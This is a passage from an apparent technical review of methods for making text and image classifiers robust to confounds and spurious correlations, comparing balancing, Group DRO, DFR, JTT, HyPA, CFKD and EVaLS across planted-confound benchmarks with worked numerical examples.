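Veitch and colleagues tested their two penalties on data with a planted confound. They took the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The task was to predict whether the reviewer gave four or five stars. They randomly assigned each review a 0 or 1. If it was 1, they changed "the" to "thexxxxx" and "and" to "andxxxxx", and if it was 0, they used the ending "yyyyy" instead. They then sampled the reviews so that this number matched the label in 30% of cases. A model that looked only at the endings could therefore be right up to 70% of the time.

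Swapping the endings gives the exact text that the other result of the coin would have produced. An experimenter can then observe both X(0) and X(1), which never appear together in ordinary data, and count how often the prediction changes.

A reviewer forms an opinion before writing the review, so the appropriate choice under the theory is the conditional penalty, which compares predictions within each label. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at many strengths. With the conditional penalty, swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, and accuracy on ordinary test reviews barely fell. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only when accuracy was very low.

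The low rate of flips is informative because a model can pass a conditional independence test no matter how strongly its predictions depend on the confound, as *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* shows.

They then used sentiment as a more natural confound, with the star rating as a proxy. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", where the label causes the text. In both, sentiment and label matched in 30% of the training reviews. For the category task, they created this association by choosing which reviews to include. For the helpfulness task, they required positive and negative reviews to have different numbers of votes to count as helpful.

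No exact counterfactual exists for sentiment, so the researchers used fixed lists to swap positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty backfired in the category task, as noted in the theory section.

Veitch and colleagues also changed the proportion of test reviews in which sentiment and label matched. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as this proportion rose above the 30% seen in training, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models trained with the matched penalty were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions, but their accuracy fell much less as the proportion changed. Unlike on Reddit, the models that relied less on the confound were also more accurate on new data. This is probably because reversing the association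 between sentiment and label made relying on sentiment harmful, whereas topic had only become a weaker clue on the unrelated Reddit forums.

The researchers did not plant the confound in MNLI, where negation words are common in contradictory sentence pairs. Because the label came first in MNLI, the conditional penalty should work better than the marginal penalty. It greatly improved worst-group accuracy while slightly lowering overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

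These experiments compare the penalties with each other and with ordinary training. Veitch and colleagues did not include Group DRO, although Sagawa and colleagues had used it on the same MNLI groups.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022), a later study of images, included a general robustness method, IRM, though on unequal terms. The paper's own method chooses an independence penalty according to how each attribute is related to the label. On coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changed between training and test, this method was 70.4% accurate. IRM was 50.0% accurate, no better than guessing, while ordinary training scored 30.9%, a marginal penalty 29.7% and a conditional penalty 29.4%.

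Kaur and colleagues present the 40-point gap as evidence for choosing the right kind of independence. But their method penalised dependence on colour, while the other two penalties matched representations across environments where the link between colour and label varied in strength. Some of the gap may therefore come from knowing that colour was the confound.

### The limits of planted confounds

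Experiments with a planted confound are most convincing when a method fails, because the conditions favor the method. The researcher knows how the data were generated, has a perfect record of the confound, and can change it without changing anything else. If adversarial training can't stop a classifier from using sentence length under these conditions, it is unlikely to do better with a confound recorded with errors.

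A success is harder to carry over to real data. The ending on "thexxxxx" has no meaning, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it, but the label often depends on negation words. For such features, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* finds that balancing the data does not make performance equal with and without the feature, and that removing the feature from the representation does substantial harm. The improvement on MNLI shows that a penalty can still help with such a feature, but choosing the right strength matters more.

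Sentiment falls between these two cases. Swapping "great" for "terrible" leaves the rest of a positive review unchanged, so the test covers only part of how sentiment affects a text. The swap may also change how useful the review is, so a model that reacts to it isn't necessarily wrong.

The researcher who plants a confound also decides how strong it is in training and what happens to it in the test data. These choices largely determine how much a method appears to help. In the two-hospital example, replacing the hospital rule with the evidence rule lowers accuracy by five points at the training prevalences but raises it by 55 if the prevalences are swapped. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) planted a special token in front of online comments in a toxic language detection task. It also flipped a quarter of the labels to make the token a comparatively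 strong clue. The best weight for the invariance penalty depended on the data the model would face in use.

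## Benchmarks that run both kinds of method under one protocol

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared confound-removal methods with each other or with ordinary training. To compare these methods with general robustness training, researchers have to run both on the same data, with the same model and the same tuning effort.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, made a broad start. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms, including Group DRO, JTT, DFR, IRM and an MMD penalty, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They split the probability of a label into three factors, where x_core is the part of the input that represents the label and a is an attribute such as the hospital:

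P(y | x) = P(y) × [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)].

In the original two-hospital example, for a note from hospital A with positive evidence, the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Hospital A supplies 80% of the positive notes with positive evidence but 65% of all notes with positive evidence, so the third factor is 0.8/0.65 ≈ 1.23. The product is 0.92, the probability that ordinary training would learn. Joint balancing makes the third factor 1, which reduces the product to 0.75.

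A spurious correlation distorts the third factor, but an attribute value that is rare or missing in training can distort it too. An uneven mix of labels distorts the first factor. Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms helped the worst group under some of these shifts but not others. They classify only four of their 12 datasets as containing a spurious correlation, so an average over all 12 is weak evidence of which method best handles a known confound.

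They also found that choosing among trained models by accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without any attribute labels. In the two-hospital example, choosing this way would select the hospital rule, which is the shortcut, because it is right on 80% of both the positive and the negative notes, while the evidence rule is right on 75% of each.

### Text with one recorded confound

Tan and colleagues reused much of this training and tuning procedure in their toolkit, but studied only confounding shift. In every dataset, half the examples are positive, and each of the two sources supplies half the examples. They train at log₁₀ α = −0.6, so α is about 1/4 and the prevalences at the two sources are 20% and 80%, as in the two-hospital example. The main test reverses the association by setting log₁₀ α to 0.6, which swaps the two prevalences.

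In three of the datasets, the confound is the source of the data. In SHAC, the task is to detect drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions. In MIMIC-Location, the task is to predict death in hospital, and the confound is whether the patient arrived through the emergency room. The hate speech data combine posts from a white supremacist forum with synthetic text. In three other datasets, the confound is an attribute: the patient's sex, whether a text is fiction, or whether an online comment mentions Black people.

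For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers fine-tuned BERT with 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best one with five random seeds. They chose both the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the same association as the training data.

"Worst group" means something different here than it has so far. Tan and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy changes almost linearly with log α, which explains 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation on the three source datasets. If their groups were the four combinations of label and source, a confounding shift could change the score only through sampling error, because accuracy within each combination doesn't depend on how many examples it contributes. Their groups must therefore be the sources themselves, and the score is the accuracy at the source where the model does worse.

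| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | Hate speech | Average, source datasets | Average, attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
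| JTT | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial removal (DANN) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial removal given the label (CDANN) | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| LfF | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Downsampling, which discards examples, and upsampling, which repeats them, are both forms of joint balancing. They gained seven or eight points over ordinary training on the source datasets and much more on the attribute datasets. On the fiction task, for example, downsampling raised the score from 0.36 to 0.63. The spread between seeds was often 0.03 to 0.06 on a single dataset, so the ranking of methods that averaged between 0.56 and 0.59 means little.

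### Why simple balancing won

Balancing stops the source from predicting the label, and the other two methods near the top do something similar. DFR retrains its last layer on a jointly balanced subset. LISA trains on blends of two examples, which either share a label and come from different sources, or share a source and have different labels. In the first kind of blend, each source contributes half on average whatever the label, so the source no longer predicts the label. In the second kind, each label contributes half whatever the source. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from this balancing rather than from the blending.

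Downsampling did best even though it kept the fewest examples. At these prevalences, it keeps only 40% of the training data, or about 400 notes on MIMIC-Location. Upsampling keeps all the data but shows the network the same few counterexamples repeatedly, and a large network can memorise them while still relying on the shortcut.

Group DRO was at a disadvantage because the toolkit's version takes the worst case over the two sources instead of the four groups, a choice that favoured the shortcut in the two-hospital example. It matched ordinary training to two decimal places on both averages, but we can't infer from these results how Group DRO would have done over all four groups.

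The MMD penalty and DANN aim at marginal independence, but Tan and colleagues derive independence *within each label* as the right goal. The toolkit doesn't include the conditional MMD penalty. It does include CDANN, whose adversary sees the label, but CDANN did no better than ordinary training despite having this target.

Every method used attribute labels for model selection, including JTT and LfF, which don't use them in training. This makes the comparison more even, but the labels gave less protection against the shortcut than one might expect. Selecting by the worst source favours the shortcut for the same reason that the toolkit's Group DRO objective does, whereas selecting by the worst of the four groups would have favoured the evidence. This probably hurt JTT most, because Liu and colleagues had found it essential to choose JTT's settings by the worst of the four groups.

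However, a better selection rule would not have produced a satisfactory model from ordinary training, even if it had used the shifted test data to choose the best time to stop. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy after the shift throughout training, and it never came close to the accuracy before the shift.

### What balancing repaired

A second measure in the paper's appendix, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), shows that the gains came from ranking examples better across the two sources, with little change within each source. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and random ranking gives about 0.5 on these data. When Tan and colleagues ranked the examples from both sources together after the shift, ordinary training averaged 0.51 on the attribute datasets, upsampling 0.65 and downsampling 0.71. When they ranked each source separately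 and averaged the two results, the same three methods scored 0.69, 0.70 and 0.69.

So the ordinary models had learned to use real evidence about as well as the balanced ones. Their errors came from raising all the scores from one source and lowering all those from the other, which ruins a joint ranking but keeps the order within each source. The source datasets show a smaller version of the same pattern. On the joint ranking, ordinary training scored 0.69 and downsampling 0.76. Within sources, they scored 0.74 and 0.73. A hospital that only ranks its own patients would have gained almost nothing from balancing here, but one that applies a common cut-off to patients from two sites would have gained a lot.

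This also explains the nearly straight lines. A model trained at α = 1/4 that uses only the source to predict has an accuracy of 1/(1 + α) on each source, where α is now the value in the test data. Its accuracy is 91% at log₁₀ α = −1, 80% at −0.6, 50% at 0, 20% at 0.6 and 9% at 1. A model that uses only the evidence stays at 75% for every α. The slope of the line therefore measures reliance on the source. Tan and colleagues recommend measuring this slope before deployment by resampling test data to different values of α, because accuracy under the training conditions did not predict accuracy after the shift. A team could then estimate current performance from the α of its incoming data.

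The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark covers only one confound with two values, equal shares of each label and source, and a training association in one direction. Rare confound values would make balancing much harder, because the size of the rarest group limits how many examples downsampling can keep.

### The missing back-door adjustment

Tan and colleagues recommend back-door adjustment in their discussion for models that prove sensitive to the confound, but they left it out of their main comparison. They report in the appendix that it did worse than the alternatives, and give its scores on five of the six datasets.

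| Dataset | Ordinary training | Back-door adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mortality, confounded by sex | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Fiction and non-fiction | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Online comments | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The results for back-door adjustment varied across datasets. On mortality confounded by sex, it beat every method except downsampling, upsampling and LISA, but on SHAC it lost 31 points. The comparison is uneven, because back-door adjustment ran with default settings while ordinary training used settings selected from 16 draws.

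The recommendation is based mainly on earlier studies with fixed text features, which suit the method better. This benchmark gives little support for extending the recommendation to fine-tuned networks.

### Subtracting a learned confound

The same five researchers, in a different order, published a method of their own in the same year. In the study of prompt arithmetic, Sheng and colleagues leave a language model's weights frozen and train only a soft prompt, a list of vectors that they place in front of each text. Their method, hybrid prompt arithmetic (HyPA), has three steps:

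1. Train a prompt P_t to predict the label in the ordinary way.
2. Replace the model near P_t with its linear approximation, f(x; P_t) + ∇f(x; P_t)ᵀτ, and find the change τ that best predicts the confound.
3. Use the prompt P_t + λτ, where λ sets how far to move along that change and can be negative.

In the two-hospital example, the ordinary model adds 1.39 to the log-odds for every note from A and subtracts 1.39 for every note from B. If τ raised the log-odds by 1 for notes from A and lowered them by 1 for notes from B, then λ = −1.39 would cancel the hospital's effect without changing the effect of the medical evidence. A real network only approximates this because the linear formula is accurate only near P_t. τ may also contain some of the medical evidence, because that evidence helps predict the hospital.

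HyPA belongs with the deconfounding methods because it uses the attribute label of every training example to find the unwanted direction and aims for independence from the confound within each label. Sheng and colleagues tested it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on five datasets built with the toolkit. They trained at α = 0.2 and tested at α = 5, and vice versa.

They first compared HyPA with two simpler versions, one that trains both prompts in the ordinary way and one that uses the linear approximation for both. When trained at α = 0.2, HyPA had the highest AUPRC after the reversal on four of the five datasets. On online comments it reached 0.788, compared with 0.534 and 0.536 for the simpler versions. When trained at α = 5, it had the highest AUPRC on only two datasets. The fully linear version's results often changed least as α changed, but mainly because it had learned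 little. On online comments, its results stayed close to chance.

The direction of the association made a large difference on SHAC. After the reversal, HyPA's AUPRC was 0.919 with training at α = 0.2 but 0.654 with training at α = 5, where the standard deviation across seeds was 0.200. The main benchmark tested only the first direction, so its rankings might change in the other.

Sheng and colleagues also report that HyPA beat Group DRO, JTT, DFR, IRM and DANN on nearly all of the five datasets, measured by average AUPRC across the test shifts. They left out upsampling and downsampling, the two best methods in the toolkit benchmark, as well as ordinary training and back-door adjustment. The five methods that HyPA beat had gained little over ordinary training on much of the same data, although DFR was a partial exception.

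Four datasets appear in both papers, which allows a rough check. The next table gives AUPRC after the reversal, with examples from both sources ranked together. All results except HyPA's come from Tan and colleagues.

| Method | SHAC | Hate speech | Online comments | Mortality, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
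| JTT | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| IRM | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DANN | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| DFR | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Upsampling | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Downsampling | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| HyPA, trained at α = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Both balancing methods score higher than HyPA on all four datasets. On online comments, HyPA again clearly beats the five robustness and adversarial baselines, but on hate speech it comes last in the table. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because one fine-tuned all of BERT while the other trained only a prompt for GPT-2, and HyPA faced a slightly stronger shift. In both papers, Group DRO, JTT, IRM and DANN give little protection in this setting. Whether HyPA adds anything to simple balancing remains untested.

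HyPA's advantage may also depend on model size. On SHAC and hate speech, HyPA raised the average AUPRC of the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 from 0.807 to 0.845. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the simplest form of prompt arithmetic scored 0.9128 and HyPA scored 0.9123.

HyPA did not always erase the confound from the representation. On SHAC and hate speech, a linear classifier could still identify the source from it, though the difference between sources had less effect on the task prediction. On the mortality data, extreme values of λ reduced both that effect and the classifier's accuracy, so the representation had lost some information about the source.

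### Images with eight counterexamples

Balancing requires examples that go against the usual association, and the toolkit's training sets contained at least about 100 in each small group. Delzer and Bender tested image classifiers with far fewer. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each of the smallest groups, and their validation sets had 200, with two in each of those groups.

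Four tasks each have two datasets, one symmetric and one asymmetric. In the symmetric version, the confound has one value for 98% of one class and the other value for 98% of the other class, which makes α either 49 or 1/49. In the asymmetric version, the confound is evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other. The tasks, with their confounds in parentheses, are judging the brightness of a small square (the background), detecting smiles (a watermark), detecting blond hair (gender), and finding cancer in tissue samples from Camelyon17 (the tint of each hospital's images). A ninth dataset contains images of ovarian follicles, where size is a misleading clue to maturity. This dataset is small but keeps its natural proportions.

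All the methods started from the same biased network. Group DRO and DFR represented general robustness training. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, remove a named confound. Both first find the direction in the representation that separates images with the confound from images without it. P-ClArC then projects that direction out, much like linear erasure, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along that direction.

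The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates the missing examples. An image generator edits each image until the biased classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then labels the result. If the teacher gives it the original label, the classifier must have responded to an irrelevant change, such as a different tint in a tissue sample. CFKD then adds the edited image to the training set with that label. This enlarges the small groups, so CFKD is also a form of balancing, but it adds generated images instead of discarding or repeating existing ones.

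The next table shows Delzer and Bender's results, averaged over datasets. Mean group accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies for the four combinations of label and confound. The last two columns cover the five datasets for which they could also infer the confound labels.

| Method | Mean group accuracy, nine datasets | Worst-group accuracy, nine datasets | Mean group accuracy, five datasets, true labels | Mean group accuracy, five datasets, inferred labels |
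|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It needs no confound labels, so its last two figures are the same. In worst-group accuracy, its lead over RR-ClArC falls to three points, and Group DRO draws level with P-ClArC.

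The study was not an independent test of the winner, CFKD, because Sidney Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced it. Delzer and Bender both worked on a follow-up in 2025. CFKD also had help that the other methods lacked. In practice its teacher should be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. Delzer and Bender refused to give DFR any additional images for retraining because they considered this an unfair advantage, yet CFKD received answers from a network that had learned from many more counterexamples.

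DFR and Group DRO also ran under unfavourable conditions. DFR works best on held-out images, but here it reused 32 training images. The biased network usually classified these perfectly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it raised mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD's 83.9%. Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that had already memorised the small groups.

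### Inferred labels and tiny validation sets

In practice, nobody may have recorded the confound, so Delzer and Bender also tried to infer it. They used SpRAy, which maps the parts of each image that influenced the classifier and then groups similar maps. For four of the nine datasets, they got no usable labels. For the other five, automatic clustering almost always failed, and they had to draw the groups by hand on a plot, already knowing which confound to look for. A team without that knowledge should therefore expect worse results with inferred labels.

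The quality of the labels depended on how simple the confound was. They were almost perfect for background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the small groups belonged there. On the blond-hair task, SpRAy tended to group the photographs by background colour instead of gender.

With inferred labels, Group DRO lost less than one point of mean group accuracy on average, and the other three methods that need labels lost between three and four points. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. Individual results went both up and down, though. For example, RR-ClArC gained seven points on the symmetric squares and lost 11 on the follicles.

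Part of this instability comes from the validation sets. When a group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the mean over four groups by 12.5 points. A biased model that is right on 30% of such images has a 9% chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings can easily select one that was lucky. On the follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the settings that did best on the validation data, while a different way of finding the confound's direction would have given 81.1%. CFKD avoided this problem because its stopping point depends on how often the teacher agrees with the classifier about the edited images.

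The hospital tint produced the least clear ranking of methods. On the asymmetric version, CFKD left mean group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, the best result of any method. Unlike in the toolkit benchmark, Group DRO used all four combinations of label and confound as groups, so the images on which the shortcut failed formed a separate group.

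## Experiments with more than one confound

Most of the experiments so far had one important confound, which the researchers knew about. Real data usually contain several, and a team may have recorded only one of them. For example, after Schrouff and colleagues balanced for the colour of the strip, their model could still use the green cross.

Suppose that, in the two-hospital example, doctors at both hospitals dictate 80% of their positive notes and type 80% of their negative ones. A model can recognise dictated notes because they read differently, but nobody has recorded which notes were dictated. Dictation adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds, just as hospital A does, while the evidence still adds or subtracts 1.10. Any two of these clues outweigh the third, so the most accurate classifier predicts the label that at least two of them favour.

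If the team now balances the data by hospital, the hospital contributes nothing. Dictation outweighs the evidence, and the best classifier follows dictation alone.

| Clues that mislead, apart from the evidence | Share of training notes | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, hospital balanced | Accuracy, both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Hospital only | 16% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
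| Dictation only | 16% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Balancing stopped the classifier from using the hospital as a cue. But its accuracy on typed positive notes from A and dictated negative notes from B fell from 75% to 0%, because the evidence in those notes had outweighed the dictation cue only when combined with the hospital cue.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

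In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car onto a background and adding an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Background and object each match the car in 95% of the training images, so both mismatch in only 0.25%.

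Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that last group, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background or only the object is unusual. They tested methods that use shortcut labels, including Group DRO and DFR, and methods that infer them, including JTT and LfF. Many of these methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) later found the same pattern with JTT, which closed the background gap on UrbanCars but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

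Their evidence from natural images is less clear. Many of the carton pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every test image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for this network and by 52 points for one trained on images with altered textures to make it rely less on texture. The second network may therefore rely more on the watermark, but with 50 test images per class, the difference amounts to six pictures. Its overall accuracy also fell less, by 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

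Alavi worked out when the effect occurs in a simple model where each clue agrees with the label independently of the others, as in the hospital example. Let s_c be the log-odds that the evidence contributes and s_j the log-odds from shortcut j. When the evidence is right, the classifier is correct exactly when

s_c + Σ_{j helps} s_j − Σ_{j misleads} s_j > 0,

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that remain in use. Removing a shortcut that helps lowers the total by s_j, and this turns a correct answer into a wrong one if the total was no larger than s_j. For a typed positive note from A, the total is 1.10 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.10, and removing the hospital takes away 1.39.

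Each removal raises the lowest total, which belongs to examples on which every remaining shortcut misleads. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls in this model, even when accuracy in other groups does. A team also doesn't need to find every shortcut. If doctors dictated 70% of positive notes and 30% of negative ones, dictation would contribute only 0.85, and balancing by hospital would be enough for the evidence to determine the prediction.

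Alavi tested the rule on bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% with ordinary training to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks, and 98.2% with both randomised.

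The side effect was much larger in small pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Removing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The edits removed the shortcuts exactly, so incomplete removal can't explain the drop. The animals were hard to recognise, and when the legitimate clue is weak, correct classification depends more on help from shortcuts.

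Shortcuts in real data may be less separate than the rule assumes. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers. It notes that one word or word-piece can carry more than one shortcut, and leaves how they interact as an open question.

### Seven confounds and one label

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared "explicit" methods, which use the unwanted attribute during training, with "implicit" ones, which don't. They used the same network for every method on a given dataset and chose settings by unbiased validation accuracy, so even the implicit methods benefited from some knowledge of the biases.

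CelebA is the blond-hair task, with gender as its one named confound. In Biased MNIST, a model must recognise a digit in a three-by-three grid. Seven attributes, such as the background colour and the digit's position, each take a value typical of that digit in 70% of training images but only 10% of test images. GQA consists of questions about photographs, and its biases include some answers being more common than others and some objects often appearing together.

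| Method | Type | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Explicit | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Explicit | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Explicit | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn (LNL) | Explicit | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Explicit | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | Implicit | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
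| Spectral decoupling | Implicit | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

The figures are unbiased accuracies in per cent. RUBi gives more weight to examples whose labels can't be predicted from the named attribute. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so that the model learns other features besides the dominant one.

Three of the five explicit methods gained about seven or eight points on CelebA, but all five did worse than ordinary training on Biased MNIST and GQA. The implicit methods did better on those two datasets, though unevenly. LfF gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST but lost 2.5 on CelebA. It gained only 0.3 points on GQA, in a single run.

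For the Biased MNIST column, Shrestha and colleagues named one attribute at a time, so the explicit methods had little chance of improving accuracy. If the seven attributes vary independently for each digit, a rule that ignores the digit's shape and takes a vote among the attributes is right on about 98% of the training images. If a method completely removed one attribute, a vote among the other six would still be right on about 97%. This explains why the explicit methods did not improve accuracy, but not why they reduced it. One likely cause of the reduction is weighting all 100 combinations of digit and attribute equally. Each image in a rare combination then gets 21 times the weight of one in a common combination, so a small part of the data dominates training.

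The explicit methods failed even with all seven attributes named. This was hardly a fair test of full knowledge for methods that work on groups, because ten digits and seven attributes with ten values each define 100 million groups, and the whole MNIST collection has 70,000 images. Grouping is also difficult for GQA, which has no obvious attribute to name. Shrestha and colleagues tried four ways of grouping its questions, which produced between two and 133,328 groups.

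Using information about the confound does not always hurt performance on such data. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a later version of Biased MNIST in which each attribute matches the digit 95% of the time. Ordinary training scored 36.8% and Group DRO 19.2%, but predictive group invariance, an explicit method that pushes predictions towards the same distribution in different groups, scored 48.6%. However, a network designed to favour simple explanations scored highest, at 65.0%, without using attribute labels.

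Of the five explicit methods, only LNL, the adversarial one, directly trains the model to remove information about the attribute from its representation. It scored about one point below ordinary training on CelebA and Biased MNIST and 16 points below on GQA.

### One attribute labelled, one hidden

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, isolated the problem with two attributes. Each image in their Dominoes dataset has a photograph on top, which determines the class, and a handwritten digit or an item of clothing below. The type of lower picture and its colour, red or green, both correlate with the class. The type matched the class 75% of the time. Methods could use labels for the type, but labels for the colour were withheld until the final test.

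DFR retrained the model's last layer on data balanced by label and type. As the hidden colour correlation grew stronger, DFR fell further behind an oracle that also balanced colour. With a colour correlation of 95%, its performance was 34.55% below the oracle's. This gap is unsurprising, because colour still matched the class in about 95% of the retraining images.

The paper's own method, EVaLS, also retrains the last layer, but on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples in each class. It then chooses settings by the worst accuracy across groups inferred from the original model's behaviour. A variant, EVaLS-GL, chooses them using the known attribute's labels instead. Both beat DFR, and EVaLS, which doesn't use those labels, did best. High-loss examples tend to include those with misleading colours, whether or not anyone has recorded the colour. But choosing settings by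 the known attribute can favour a model that handles the type well and the colour badly.

Worst-group accuracies on standard image datasets show what the labels are worth when they cover the attribute that matters.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| EVaLS-GL | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
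| EVaLS | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one labelled attribute, and methods that train on its labels score higher there. On UrbanCars, where one of the two shortcuts has no labels, both versions of EVaLS score higher. However, EVaLS itself leads DFR by only 2.5 points, and Ghaznavi and colleagues designed both the method and the Dominoes test.

### What a method can fairly be blamed for

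If a team balances its notes by hospital and then finds that its classifier relies on dictation, balancing has still done what the team wanted, which was to stop the model from using the hospital. An experiment that counts the hidden colour against a method built to remove a named attribute tests that method on the other question, whether the model fails anywhere because of a feature it shouldn't use. The test is fairer to DFR, because its original paper presents retraining the last layer as sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations, without limiting the claim to correlations a developer has labelled.

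Implicit methods rely on an assumption in place of explicit information about the confounds. Alavi notes that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. No method can choose between them from those data alone. LfF and JTT assume that the first model's mistakes reveal the shortcut.

JTT's assumption fails in the example with dictation. The first model predicts the label that most of the three clues indicate, so its mistakes are the notes on which at least two clues are wrong. JTT multiplies the weight of these notes by λ. Only the hospital is wrong on 12% of all notes, and only the hospital is right on 4%, so the second model follows the evidence on these notes only if 12 > 4λ, or λ < 3. Only the evidence is right on 3% of all notes, and only the evidence is wrong on 16%, so the model follows the evidence on these notes only if 3λ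 > 16, or λ > 5.3. No λ satisfies both conditions. The best worst-group accuracy that JTT can reach here is 25%, compared with 75% from balancing both confounds.

EVaLS also has conditions. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that a balanced set exists at the two ends of the loss range if the model's scores vary more for the rarer examples than for the common ones. If they vary less, the two sets of scores have to be far enough apart. Inferring groups for tuning can also fail. In datasets with a spurious correlation, the share of minority examples differed between the inferred groups by 28.7 percentage points on average. For the rarer class in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the difference was only 0.8 points, so those groups were of little use for choosing a model.

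### Finding the confound first

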